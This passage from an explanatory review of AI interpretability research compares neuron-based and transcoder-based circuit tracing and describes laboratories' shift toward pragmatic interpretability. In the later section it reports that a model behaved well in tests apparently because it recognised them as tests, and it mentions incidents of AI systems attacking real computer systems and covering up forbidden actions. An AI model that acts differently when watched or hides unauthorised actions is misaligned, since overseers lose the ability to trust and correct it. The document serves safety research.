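| GAIA2 (long tasks for agents) | 12,374 tokens | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 116 tokens | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus (coding) | 169 tokens | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about one in five failures passed the filter. The filter is deliberately strict, and it could also exclude a failure because the model lacked the ability to recover from any single token. But the low share shows that a realistic mistake can seldom be traced to one token with one clear correction. Transcoder graphs have the same problem.

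The GAIA2 inputs are also more than a hundred times as long as the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues could handle. Tan and colleagues handled this length by using less detailed graphs, with one node for each token position at each layer instead of nodes for features. Such a graph can show which parts of a long input contributed to the model's mistake, but not which concepts the model represented along the way. Even so, limited computing resources restricted them to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. They conclude that attribution gives informative signals for some failures but not all.

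### Trained features or the model's own neurons

Neurons require no extra training, leave no error nodes, and are available at every stage of a model's training. If people can interpret them, most of the resources spent on transcoders are unnecessary.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Goodfire in October 2026, describes two results from 2023 that seemed at the time to be strong evidence against using neurons as units. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition, in which concepts overlap in the same neurons, could explain these results, and many researchers began training sparse autoencoders, and later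 transcoders, to separate the concepts.

Some comparisons may have made neurons look worse than they are. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work usually treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons". Each of those coordinates sums contributions from thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is the single value that comes out of the nonlinear function, before this summing. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

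The researchers then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. The test did not include transcoders, so it does not show whether neurons give clearer graphs than a CLT. The circuits were far less compact when measured in edges, with about 100,000 needed to reach 80% faithfulness.

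*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. A language model given a written description of a neuron could tell passages that activate that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

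However, random text is an easy comparison, because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" rules out nearly all random passages, even if the neuron responds to only some mentions of Colorado. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description reversed 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions work best for the strongest activations, which are also the ones the model depends on most. Weak activations are harder to describe, and some neurons have several unrelated roles.

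Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings grew outwards from an original one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

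The example is plausible, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably say that "iy" and "do it yourself" are unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change with what counts as related and with how many weak activations the audit includes, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Judging neurons by their effects avoids some of this ambiguity. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

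The same study found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although most of them represent something related to the fact. A circuit can therefore be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. In the Dallas graph, for example, a person had to pick out 23 of 257 neurons to describe the computation. Transcoder features can express some computations with fewer units, which is their main remaining advantage.

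In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without extra training detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

It is unclear how far these findings extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) observes in a forum reply to Goodfire's work that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures. The commenter also stresses the choice of prompts, because the original hope was to explain behaviour nobody had anticipated. A neuron's description could be accurate on ordinary text but fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

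Neurons now seem the better starting point for a model that has no transcoders. Using them avoids training transcoders but leaves more units to label, because the graphs are larger. Labelling a few hundred units costs less than a dollar. Where good transcoders already exist, tracing the same prompt with both neurons and transcoders would be a useful check, as it was for the Texas step.

### How laboratories have judged the return

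Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later decided that the field had invested too much in them. In December 2025, the team said it was turning to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, building something more complicated only if those fail.

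Disappointing results were one reason. Google DeepMind's researchers write that trained features still leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away, and that self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Most existing techniques also struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length. The team had measured its progress by how accurately and sparsely autoencoders reconstructed activations, but found that these measures were poor indicators of whether the features were useful. The researchers had predicted that classifiers built on the features would generalise better to new kinds of data, but in practical tasks they mostly did not.

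Their main example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. The post says that the edit itself could have introduced some misalignment, but describes this as unlikely.

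The team still regards trained features as good tools for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as planning or a hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose. The bias studies fit this advice, since the edit that worked best in hiring decisions used a simple difference between averages.

Anthropic's shift towards near-term safety work, which Lindsey described in December 2026, has more to do with urgency. He cites the concern that models write down less of their reasoning, as well as incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the context influenced its decision. The team still does basic research, including on ways to describe a model's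 thinking at a higher level than individual components.

Large companies still have some interest in detailed decomposition. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

In favour of continuing, a commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from such discoveries. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a related objection, that pragmatic researchers judge work on a model's internals and work on its text by the same results, even though work on internals takes more resources. It argues that the projects that survive are then the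 ones that improve a metric, whether or not they explain anything.

Google DeepMind's researchers accept part of this. They disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, and they describe full reverse-engineering as one of several bets. Their claim is about what an additional researcher should do, given that many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work.

The neuron studies of late 2026 came after that decision and weaken one of the reasons for it, because a graph made of neurons has no reconstruction error. The other reasons still hold. Models can compensate for an ablated neuron, and an agent's mistake can depend on thousands of tokens of context.
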